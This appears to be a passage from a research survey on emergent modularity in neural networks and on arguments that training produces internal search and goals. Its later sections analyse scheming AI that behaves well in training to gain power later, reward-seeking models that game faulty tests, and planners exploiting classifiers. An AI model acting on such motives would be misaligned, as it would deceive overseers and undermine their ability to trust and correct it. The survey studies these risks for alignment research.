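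A few large weights can lower the score by chance, so the team also compared each network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Six large image classifiers were more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks were mixed, but dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made many of them more modular. Relative to shuffled copies, networks trained to add two digits shown side by side were more modular than networks trained to name the digit shown in a pair of images. Even so, a forerunner of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

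These scores measure only connections. To study function, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze trained networks and searched for small sets of weights that could still perform one subtask. When a network learned both addition and multiplication, the two operations used largely different weights in the hidden layers. But a network trained to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair, learned addition separately for each pair. After the researchers deleted every weight that the first sum needed, a simple feedforward network still got 94% of the second sums right.

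The two adders are separate parts, so the network is modular in one sense, but a compressed solution would store addition once and reuse it. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to send data to the right place and transform it.

Large language models, which learn from far more varied data, show clearer specialisation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning). They made pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference. They then compared the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most in each task. On average, two tasks from the same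 domain shared 12.9% of their combined top neurons, while two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%.

To check that these neurons mattered, the team replaced their activity on one prompt with their activity on the other prompt in the pair. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The domains are therefore fairly independent, but they are loose groupings, since two tasks from the same domain shared only about a quarter of their top neurons.

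These models' training objective does not penalise active neurons, so specialisation cannot require the pressure to save energy that might explain it in brains. It is less clear what specialisation does require. GPT-2, an early language model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. That suggests specialisation comes with ability, but GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other models and was trained on less data.

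*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard by testing whether small groups of neurons are both necessary and sufficient for a model's behaviour. In a model with 8 billion parameters, groups of at most 128 neurons passed both tests within at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. Compact modules thus seem to account for some of the model's behaviour, with examples ranging from grammatical agreement to arithmetic, but this method did not find them for most prompts.

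### Noise that grows with activity

The most controlled test of a possible cause is in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. Its main task is modular by construction. A network with four inputs and four outputs has to learn four unrelated curves, each of which links one input to one output. The network has three hidden layers of 32 units and starts fully connected. During training, the researchers added random noise to the activity h of each hidden unit, with

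variance of the noise = σ²|h|^α

When α is 0, the noise is additive, so its size does not depend on activity. When α is 1, it resembles the Poisson noise of real neurons, and when α is 2, it is multiplicative, or proportional to activity.

To count modules, the researchers measured how similar the incoming connections of a layer's units were, and computed the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities. Each cluster gives an eigenvalue near 0, so four clean modules give four eigenvalues near 0, and the next one is much larger. Networks formed four modules when trained with Poisson-like or multiplicative noise. When trained with additive noise or no noise, they mixed the inputs and undid the mixing later.

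The extra squared error that this noise causes in the next layer averages σ² times

Σ w²|h|^α

where the sum runs over the outgoing weights w. A small linear example shows how this can penalise mixing. Suppose two inputs, only one of which is active at a time, pass through two hidden units and come out unchanged. The network can give each input its own unit, or it can spread each input evenly over both units with weights of ±0.71 and reverse this in the next layer.

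| Noise | Penalty if separate | Penalty if mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson-like (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |

Additive noise amounts to the usual penalty on squared weights, which mixing leaves unchanged. With Poisson-like noise, mixing increases the penalty. The tie between mixed and unmixed solutions under multiplicative noise matches the study's finding that this noise produced no modules in a linear network. Multiplicative noise did produce modules in networks with ReLU-like units, though the researchers could explain this result only roughly. Units that level off at high input gave weaker modules, as the researchers had predicted.

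Adding the penalty to the loss produced modules without noise, whereas a penalty on squared weights did not. Dropout also produced modules. Its random errors grow with activity, as multiplicative noise does, which may be why it made some of Filan and colleagues' networks more modular.

The results also bear on the unsettled question of whether width favours modules. A plain penalty on squared activity, Σh², produced modules too, although it left some neurons permanently inactive. If every weight leaving a layer changes by a random amount of the same typical size, the average squared disturbance to the next layer's inputs is proportional to Σh². A preference for width would therefore act much like an activity penalty in the study's layer-by-layer approximation. This is only an indirect hint, because the approximation ignores how later layers amplify or cancel the disturbance, and the study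 did not measure the width of the solutions.

Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs, because a network has to learn from the data which inputs do not affect which outputs.

With enough examples, networks trained with the noise-based penalty were more robust to noise than those trained with a penalty on squared weights, and this advantage appeared as the modules formed. A plausible reason is that each output of a non-modular network depends on irrelevant inputs whose effects normally cancel out, and noise disrupts this cancellation. However, the penalty was derived from the damage that noise does, so it might have improved robustness even without modules.

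The evidence on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, comes from networks with hand-built modules. These networks had to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from points where both inputs had the same sign. Most did about as well on points where the signs differed, while fully connected networks did much worse there. Two or three of every 20 modular networks instead learned a different function that fitted the training points but failed elsewhere. Modules can therefore help a network extrapolate, but the study did not test whether modules that arise from noise have the same benefit.

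### Penalties that leave few connections

Noise can discourage mixing, and so can a direct penalty on connections. As in the evolutionary model with the solutions (½, ½) and (1, 0), the form of the penalty determines whether two weights of ½ or a single weight of 1 receives the smaller penalty.

| Penalty on each weight | Two weights of ½ | One weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of its size | 1.41 | 1.00 |
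| ln(1 + size) | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Size (L1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Square of its size (L2) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Unlike L2, the first two penalties favour the single connection. L1 is neutral in this example, but it can remove weak connections completely because it pushes a weight toward zero with the same strength however small the weight becomes.

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) compared three of these penalties: the square root, L1 and L2. The main network received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and computed a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at separate outputs. The researchers switched off one weight at a time to see which results it affected, then scored how concentrated the important weights' effects were on single results.

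In the deepest set of hidden weights, the median score after 5,000 passes through the data was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak L1 penalty and 0.88 with a stronger one. The first layer stayed mostly shared. The square-root penalty also produced small, specialised groups of weights, and L2 did too, but to a much lesser extent. Each rule had its own outputs, which may have encouraged specialisation in the deeper layers, but separate outputs were not enough on their own, since the results differed so much between penalties.

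The team then tried to reuse the parts. They kept only the weights important for addition and fed the resulting a + b into the part for multiplication to compute a(a + b) without retraining. With the two strongest penalties tested, the recombined parts matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that rule. Recombination also worked without a penalty, although the parts were much larger. The researchers chose how to connect the parts, so the experiment does not show that a network would learn to combine them this way.

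Other results for L1 are less favourable. In the noise study, L1 produced sparse networks without clear modules, and Filan and colleagues found that it made fully connected networks less modular relative to shuffled copies. Both studies measured connections, whereas Shi and colleagues measured what the weights did, so the results may be compatible.

Penalizing long connections more than short ones can shape both a network's wiring and its function. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) gave each neuron a position and trained networks by reinforcement learning to navigate small grids. They used the logarithmic penalty from the table, scaled by the length of each connection. They also periodically let strongly connected neurons swap places with others in their layer if this reduced the total penalty. Removing either the distance scaling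 or the swapping made the networks less modular.

The resulting modules controlled movement along different axes. Disabling one module reduced up-and-down moves by 95% in one network, and disabling another reduced forward-and-back moves by 83% in a three-dimensional grid. At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the success rate fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in two tasks with moving obstacles, but by only 0.8% in a task that required walking to the correct key. In the video game Pong, which needs only simple movement, the same penalty produced a single module. The modules thus seem to reflect divisions already present in the task.

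Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained much sparser language models on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

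One circuit uses only nine connections to select a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head carries the result to the end of the text. Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the opening brackets so far. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would cause it to make errors. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which may therefore use a similar method in a more tangled form.

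*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that an automated method could explain up to 20–30% of the influential nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary ones. But sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Small circuits are also weaker evidence of modularity than separate circuits, since two small circuits can share parts.

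### Separate wiring without separate functions

A network can have clearly separated wiring and still mix its functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, varied the number of links between two densely connected groups of 100 neurons. Each group received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore identify its own digit and send the other group only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

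If a fraction p of the possible links between the groups exists, the modularity score is

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which cannot exceed 0.5 for two equal groups. Two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49. At that point, about 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction remained. At Q = 0.35, which would normally count as clear modularity, the groups showed little or no specialisation.

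Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, then looked for the conditions that make groups specialise. The groups did not specialise when the two digits were strongly correlated, because knowing one digit revealed much about the other. Few neurons, few links and separate inputs for each group all encouraged specialisation. When both groups received both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both digits by itself. A high Q in a brain or a trained network is therefore weak evidence about what its parts do.

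### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, as with the duplicate adders, and entangled if ideas that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each idea once and keeps independent ideas separate.

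Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by computing a colour from each pixel's position. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutated the chosen networks and gradually added neurons and connections. Visitors had no fixed target, and one of the images they found was a skull. The researchers then used SGD to train a network with random starting weights to draw the same skull, and the two images look practically identical.

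Each hidden neuron's activity can also be plotted as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the SGD network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output.

In the weight-sweep test, the researchers gradually changed one weight and watched how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. Sweeps of the SGD network distorted the picture without any recognisable pattern. The published examples are the best from each network, but the researchers also released all the sweeps. A skull with a wider mouth no longer matches the target and so has a higher loss, which means the test measures something different from the width of the loss minimum.

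The comparison covers only three images (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) out of thousands that visitors had found interesting. Earlier work had found similar order in many Picbreeder networks, so the claim about evolved networks is better supported than the claim about gradient descent in general.

The networks also differed in architecture. SGD could not reproduce the pictures with the original evolved wiring, so the researchers converted it into ordinary layers, which gave SGD many connections that the evolved network did not use. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved pattern of connections and retrained the other weights by gradient descent. The hidden images became partly symmetric but remained less orderly than those in the original network, so wiring seems to explain some of the difference.

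Do and colleagues also started with a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, in one case reducing 5,477 weights to 343. They scored networks by the share of weights they could disturb while an image-recognition model still identified the right object in the picture. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero, while theirs scored above zero on all three pictures. It therefore matters which connections remain, as well as how many. The score is imperfect because it also counts weights that barely affect the picture.

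The path of the search may also matter. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, so later networks could build on it, whereas SGD was trained directly on the finished image. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which NEAT was given Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the lack of a target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradients. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) recreates Picbreeder with AI agents in place of the visitors, but its main aim was to reproduce the conditions of the search, not the quality of the networks' representations.

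An open-ended search may not be necessary, because gradient descent can reach more orderly solutions if the objective rewards them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the hidden activity of the first, and rewarded the first when its activity was easy to compress. The first network then drew the butterfly with much more regular hidden patterns. On division modulo 97, a small transformer with this reward and weight decay (which steadily shrinks weights) generalised in about a twelfth as many steps as one with weight decay alone. The reward has not yet been shown to help in large language models.

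### Which causes the experiments isolate

The strongest causal evidence is for noise that grows with activity and penalties that remove connections. In the noise and multitask studies, altering these factors while keeping the network and task the same changed how modular the network became. Both effects depended on tasks with separable parts. Béna and Goodman showed directly that correlated inputs can prevent specialisation even when the wiring favours it.

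No comparable experiment exists for the four domains of thought in large language models. Training models with the same architecture and amount of data on different mixtures of tasks would test whether varied tasks cause the division into these domains. The Picbreeder comparison needs a similar control, in which a network starts with the evolved wiring and gradient descent trains it on the skull's ancestors in order, then on the skull.

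## Arguments that selection produces internal search and goals

The usual argument for expecting internal search starts from the premise that selection favors short descriptions. A planning procedure may take fewer bits to describe than a list of all the responses it can produce.

### Search as compression

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a learned system a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The name comes from the Greek for "below", because the system sits one level below gradient descent, which is itself an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in reliably, but it does not count as an optimizer because no search happens inside it.

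The argument has three premises:

1. Some tasks need complex behaviour.
2. Selection processes tend to favour compressed solutions.
3. A search procedure compresses complex behaviour, because it only has to specify how to find good actions, not what they are.

If all three hold, selection on such tasks should favour systems with internal search.

Suppose a robot has to travel between any two cells of a 100-cell grid with walls between some cells. It could use a table that lists the first move for every pair of start and goal, looking up a new entry after each move. The table would have 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries of 2 bits each, enough to specify one of four directions, for a total of 19,800 bits. A 200-cell grid would need 39,800 entries, or 79,600 bits, about four times as many.

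A search routine could instead spread outward from the goal, mark each cell with its distance, and send the robot to a neighbouring cell with a lower number. The routine has the same length for a grid of any size, but it takes longer to run on a larger one. It also needs a map of the walls. For a square grid of 100 cells, the map takes 180 bits, one for each border between neighbouring cells. The table does not need a map at run time because the process that filled it in already used the information about the walls.

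The third premise fails if a simple rule works without search. On a grid without walls, the rule "move towards the goal" is shorter than the search routine. Search becomes useful when walls create dead ends where such rules fail. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe.

Their argument does not strictly require varied tasks. Suppose training contains a single maze whose solution has 1,000 turns. Listing the turns at 2 bits each takes 2,000 bits. If the system can see the maze and a search routine takes only 1,500 bits, strong enough pressure for short descriptions would favour the search routine, which can solve other mazes too.

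### Planning with information that training lacked

A second argument is that a system that chooses at run time can use information unavailable during training. If the walls in the grid move every day, a stored table soon goes out of date, and 180 possible walls allow about 10⁵⁴ arrangements, too many to store a table for each. A search routine can plan a route from the current map.

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies (rules for choosing actions) still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits whenever it runs, and divides the rest among N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The optimization available in each situation is then

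(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. They leave f unspecified. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best choices are as follows.

| Number of situations | Bits from search | Bits from training, per situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 |

In the model, as the number of situations grows, training can put less effort into each stored response, so search takes over. But the model leaves out the main competitor to search, a stored rule that works in many situations. A rule such as "protect the king" helps in many chess positions, so training does not have to divide its effort between them. The model also leaves out the limit on how much computation a system can do at run time, though Hubinger and colleagues mention this limit.

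A system that performs very well may still be hard to reach in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to matter for search, because much of the procedure might have to be in place before it improved performance at all. The strongest chess and Go programs at the time did use search, but engineers had written it by hand.

### A search that accepts many goals

Wentworth argues that selection should favour general-purpose search, which can plan for a broad range of goals. He starts from the same preference for compact solutions, which he bases on parameter volume. He adds that a system facing varied problems does better with a few general parts than with many specialised ones.

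He also argues that large problems contain smaller ones. If the robot's exit is behind a locked door, it has to get to the key, then to the door, then to the exit. A planner that divides the problem into these steps can use the same search routine for all three if the routine accepts any destination. If the routine could only search for exits, the planner would need separate ones for keys and doors. Breaking problems down therefore creates selection pressure for a search whose goal can change, even if the final goal is always the same.

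Efficient search depends on shortcuts suited to the problem, but Wentworth argues that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal, so search can be general without being too slow. On a road map, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to most destinations. A system can also generate shortcuts by temporarily ignoring some constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and it can use the length of that line to decide which directions to explore first.

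This makes general-purpose search more plausible, but how many bits it saves depends on the tasks. If a system only needs to reach keys, doors and exits in one building, three short lists of directions might take fewer bits than a general planner.

### The cost of running a search

Ivan Vendrov objected in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that these arguments rely on the wrong kind of simplicity. A short program can be extremely slow. Bogosort, perhaps the shortest sorting method to describe, shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Sorting ten different items this way takes 3.6 million shuffles on average.

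Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size. Vendrov's example is a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training does not reward such a network for finishing early, but any computation it uses for search can't be used for better stored responses. In the grid, even a search that marks all cells at the same distance at once needs one step per unit of distance. Opposite corners of an open 100-cell grid are 18 moves apart, so 50 steps are enough. If the walls force the robot through every cell, the route has 99 moves and this search runs out of steps, while looking up the next move in a table still takes only one.

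Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov uses it to mean a process that evaluates many candidates before choosing one. Wentworth regards that as one of many search methods, and an inefficient one, and points out that human planners spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Vendrov agrees that people work this way but would not call it very search-like. His objection is therefore strong against brute-force search but weaker against the efficient planning Wentworth describes. Vendrov also accepts that search could emerge in randomly generated mazes, where stored responses would have few regularities to exploit.

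The objection weakens further if a system can save intermediate results and return to them. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that such memory would favour internal search, because it gives the system more time to compute. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer have this kind of memory, so the number of layers no longer limits how many sequential steps they can take. Extra steps still take time and money, but the limit is much looser than in Vendrov's example.

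### The genomic bottleneck

Humans are the standard example of planners produced by selection, but evolution has to compress the instructions for a brain into a genome, and gradient descent has no equivalent limit. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while a brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. That is more than 10,000 connections per bit, so the genome cannot specify each one and must instead encode compact rules for growing a brain and for learning. This limit is called the genomic bottleneck, or an information funnel by Hubinger and colleagues.

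Gradient descent, which changes connections directly, has only the weaker preferences for short descriptions discussed in earlier sections. Nobody knows how strong these preferences are in large models. Vendrov suggests that future training methods could introduce a bottleneck, for example if many distant computers had to share updates over slow links.

The genomic bottleneck does not necessarily favour search, either. A genome could encode a compact rule by which the brain learns habits during life, without storing the habits themselves. Evolution shows that selection can produce planners, but it is poor evidence that gradient descent will do so for the same reason.

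### Having a search and having a goal

The same search routine can serve different goals. The grid robot can use its routine to reach a charging station or to block a doorway. If selection favours a search that accepts many goals, as Wentworth argues, it is harder to infer a system's final goal from the fact that it searches.

Good performance in training does not determine which goal a system learns, either. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a system to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the system meets a blue door or a red object that is not a door. A system with the second goal might then plan competently towards the wrong thing.

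An objective inside a system may also fail to describe what the whole system does. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a hypothetical hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, the planner would probably find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. Belrose and Pope argue that it would not blackmail administrators to prevent lawsuits, because the classifier has learned only the features that separate safe plans from risky ones in past records.

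This example shows that a system can search and score its options without having a coherent goal in the wider world. More capable systems could still have such goals, since their internal scores could depend on a much better model of the world. Hubinger and colleagues themselves treat the link between search and coherent goals as an assumption that needs further study.

### Counting the goals that fit

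If many goals fit the training data, one might expect selection to produce the most numerous kind. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines this reasoning. It defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power for some later purpose.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during each episode (one run of the task). The model might value the coins or the reward itself, which are both fairly specific goals. A schemer could value almost anything over the long term, from paperclips to happiness, because performing well now could help it get more of it later. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest coin-collecting, so training probably produces a schemer, according to the strict counting argument.

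Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion as it stands. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that ratio is a poor guide to where Bob ate if he prefers Mexican food. Selection can also overcome enormous odds. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent could rule out half the remaining possibilities. Reaching a non-scheming goal would then take only 100 extra steps, which is few in a large training run. He finds a "hazy" version of the argument more persuasive, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because many goals lead to it and nobody has a strong reason to think training avoids them.

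Belrose and Pope reject both versions by applying the same reasoning to ordinary learning. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so a vast number of functions fit the examples. A function drawn at random from these would get about one unseen problem in 20,000 right. If we reasoned by counting functions, we would expect networks to memorise their examples and fail on everything else, but trained networks usually generalise.

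Limits on what networks can represent also don't explain why training avoids bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. Such networks exist close to the ones that ordinary training finds.

Choosing "at random" has no meaning until someone specifies how to draw. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how often a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is a third if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, a half if one picks its midpoint along a random radius, and a quarter if one picks its midpoint anywhere in the circle. The chance of drawing a particular kind of goal from a list of possible goals likewise depends on how one draws.

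### Weighing goals by volume

Several people, including Hubinger, have replied to Belrose and Pope. They agree that counting functions is a mistake but argue for counting parameter settings instead, because simple functions take up more of parameter space.

This change removes the false prediction about addition. Suppose the addition rule takes 1,000 bits to specify. Storing the answers to 992 problems, at about 14.3 bits each, takes about 14,200 bits. If every setting is equally likely, about 2^(−1,000) of settings implement the rule, while about 2^(−14,200) store the answers and do anything at all on other problems. Networks that implement the rule are therefore far more common, however many ways there are to be wrong on unseen problems.

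The parody therefore does not refute a count weighted by volume. In a comment, Steven Byrnes pointed out another difference between goals and memorised answers. A schemer does not have to store the right responses, since it can work out that giving them serves its goal. But this applies only to a model that can already reason strategically in this way.

Weighting by volume also makes the large number of possible goals matter much less. Suppose there are 2⁵⁰ possible long-term goals and specifying one takes 50 bits. Each goal then fills only 2^(−50) of the volume available to a model whose goal is still unspecified. Together the goals fill exactly that volume, so their number only offsets the 50 bits needed to specify one. The comparison then depends on how many bits the intended goal needs and how many bits a schemer needs to decide when to behave well.

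Carlsmith estimates the first of these while discussing a related argument, that training favors schemers because they can have simpler goals. A capable model has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is, so the goal only has to point to a concept the model already has. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, an efficient pointer takes 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, even the simplest possible goal would save about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

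Fifty bits is still a factor of about 10¹⁵ in volume, which could decide between solutions with exactly the same performance. But small differences in performance would outweigh it. In the Bayesian formula from the section on description length, with a billion examples, a difference in loss of less than one ten-millionth per example would cancel 50 bits. The reasoning that scheming requires might also take more than 50 bits to specify, in which case a schemer would not be simpler overall.

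The simplicity argument also implies, oddly, that if training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, and that goal happened to be "maximize hydrogen", a model trained to collect gold coins would end up trying to maximize hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because it ignores the path that training takes. If concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, that would also make training more likely to produce the intended goal.

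A weaker version of the counting argument survives. Good behaviour in training does not determine a model's goal, and the number of possible goals is a reason to investigate them but not a basis for assigning probabilities. Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, because rejecting an argument for scheming is not evidence against it. They do offer some reasons to doubt scheming, such as that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. But that reason is weaker for models that can write out their intermediate steps.

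### Predicting goals from what training rewards

More recently, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) proposes that a motivation gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen that motivation. "Motivation" here means any pattern inside the model that favours actions expected to bring about some result, even one as small as closing a bracket in a program.

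Suppose a coding model is graded on 100 automatic tests, two of which are wrong. A model that aims to write correct code passes 98, while one that aims to pass tests passes all 100 and earns more reward, so training favours it over the model its developers intended.

The post identifies three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest possible reward. Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or at something else closely tied to being selected. Schemers aim at a later consequence of being selected, such as long-term power. A "kludge" combines many narrow motivations, such as pleasing the user and passing tests, that together produce the right behaviour in training. None of these requires a separate search module, because the post's model describes behaviour without specifying the mechanism behind it.

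All three can earn the same reward, so something else has to determine which one training produces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that schemers need the extra reasoning that reward is worth pursuing only while it serves a further goal. If reward and that goal never conflict in training, this reasoning is never used and might gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Kludges may be faster than either because they don't reason about reward. One commenter on the 2025 post objected that slowness can count against a motivation only if it lowers reward, which is essentially Vendrov's point about fixed computation.

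Varied training should favour general motivations over kludges. A habit that helps in only one of 100 environments gets stronger only there, whereas reasoning about what earns reward can get stronger in all of them. *Physics of RL* (2026) studies this in a mathematical toy model, where reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough. For each tenfold fall in its starting probability, the variety needed rises by about the same factor. This result depends on the reasoning carrying over from one environment to another.

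The outcome of training also depends on where the model starts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) emphasises "rich-get-richer" effects, in which strategies that a model happens to try early become more common and so receive still more reinforcement. A motivation that would earn more reward may never develop if the model never tries the behaviour that would earn it. The 2025 post accepts this limitation and notes that many current models finish training without discovering some of the ways they could have exploited the reward.

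These arguments improve on counting goals because they refer to the training process, but they still predict several different motivations. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on AI motivations. It also predicts that motivations will change during use as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other.

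Researchers can test whether a model pursues reward. If the reward favours the intended behaviour, a model that pursues reward and one that pursues the intended goal act alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tell these apart by training models on invented documents that change their beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that pursues reward should then change its behaviour to match its new beliefs, while one that pursues the intended goal should not.

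## What competent agents provably need

The arguments for internal search depend on guesses about which solutions selection prefers. Selection theorems, the kind of result that Wentworth's programme aims for, instead start from performance, and they usually prove that a competent agent must have a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many different things, from learned simulators to video generators. Here it usually means the probabilities of what happens next for each action in each situation.

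### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that anything that controls a system well must model it. In their setup, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. If a regulator took different actions in the same state, with different outcomes, shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcome more predictable, so the regulator would not be optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and it can be simplified by dropping all but one of them.

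Conant and Ashby count any such rule from states to actions as a model, but the rule can assign the same action to every state. Suppose a regulator controls the only valve that lets water into a tank. If it keeps the valve shut, the tank stays empty whatever the pressure in the pipe. The water level is perfectly predictable, so its entropy is zero and the regulator is optimal, even though it contains no information about the pressure. An empty tank counts as a success because entropy does not measure whether an outcome is useful.

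Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the 1970 paper had what "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics. In his repaired version, the regulator has to store information before it learns which of many tasks it faces, so a single fixed response is no longer enough. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* instead treats the model as something an observer attributes to the system, and this model may be trivial.

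### Causal models from changing environments

A constant policy also fails if the environment changes in ways that alter the best action. Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent which copes with enough such changes must have learned a causal model, a description of which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. Their agent makes a single decision after learning how the environment has changed. A change can fix a variable's value, alter it by a simple rule, or be drawn at random from several such changes. For almost all such environments, the best decisions under every possible change determine the full causal model of the variables that affect the payoff.

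The proof works by finding the point at which the best decision switches. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients without examining them, and treatment is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 50%. An outbreak infects a known share q of patients, while the others have their usual risk p, so the overall risk is q + (1 − q)p. If a doctor who always makes the best decision starts treating when q reaches 37.5%, then p must be 20%. If everyone is made to smoke and the doctor now starts treating at about 16.7%, p has risen to 40%. We can therefore work out how smoking affects the disease from the doctor's decisions, even though each one is only whether to treat.

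Real agents have some regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible performance. When regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected. The theorem also excludes tasks where the agent's payoff depends on how its action changes the environment, which include most planning. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such tasks.

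### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act over many steps. They assume that the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the probabilities of each action's results are fixed. The agent sees the current state, never acts at random, and accepts goals made up of a sequence of subgoals.

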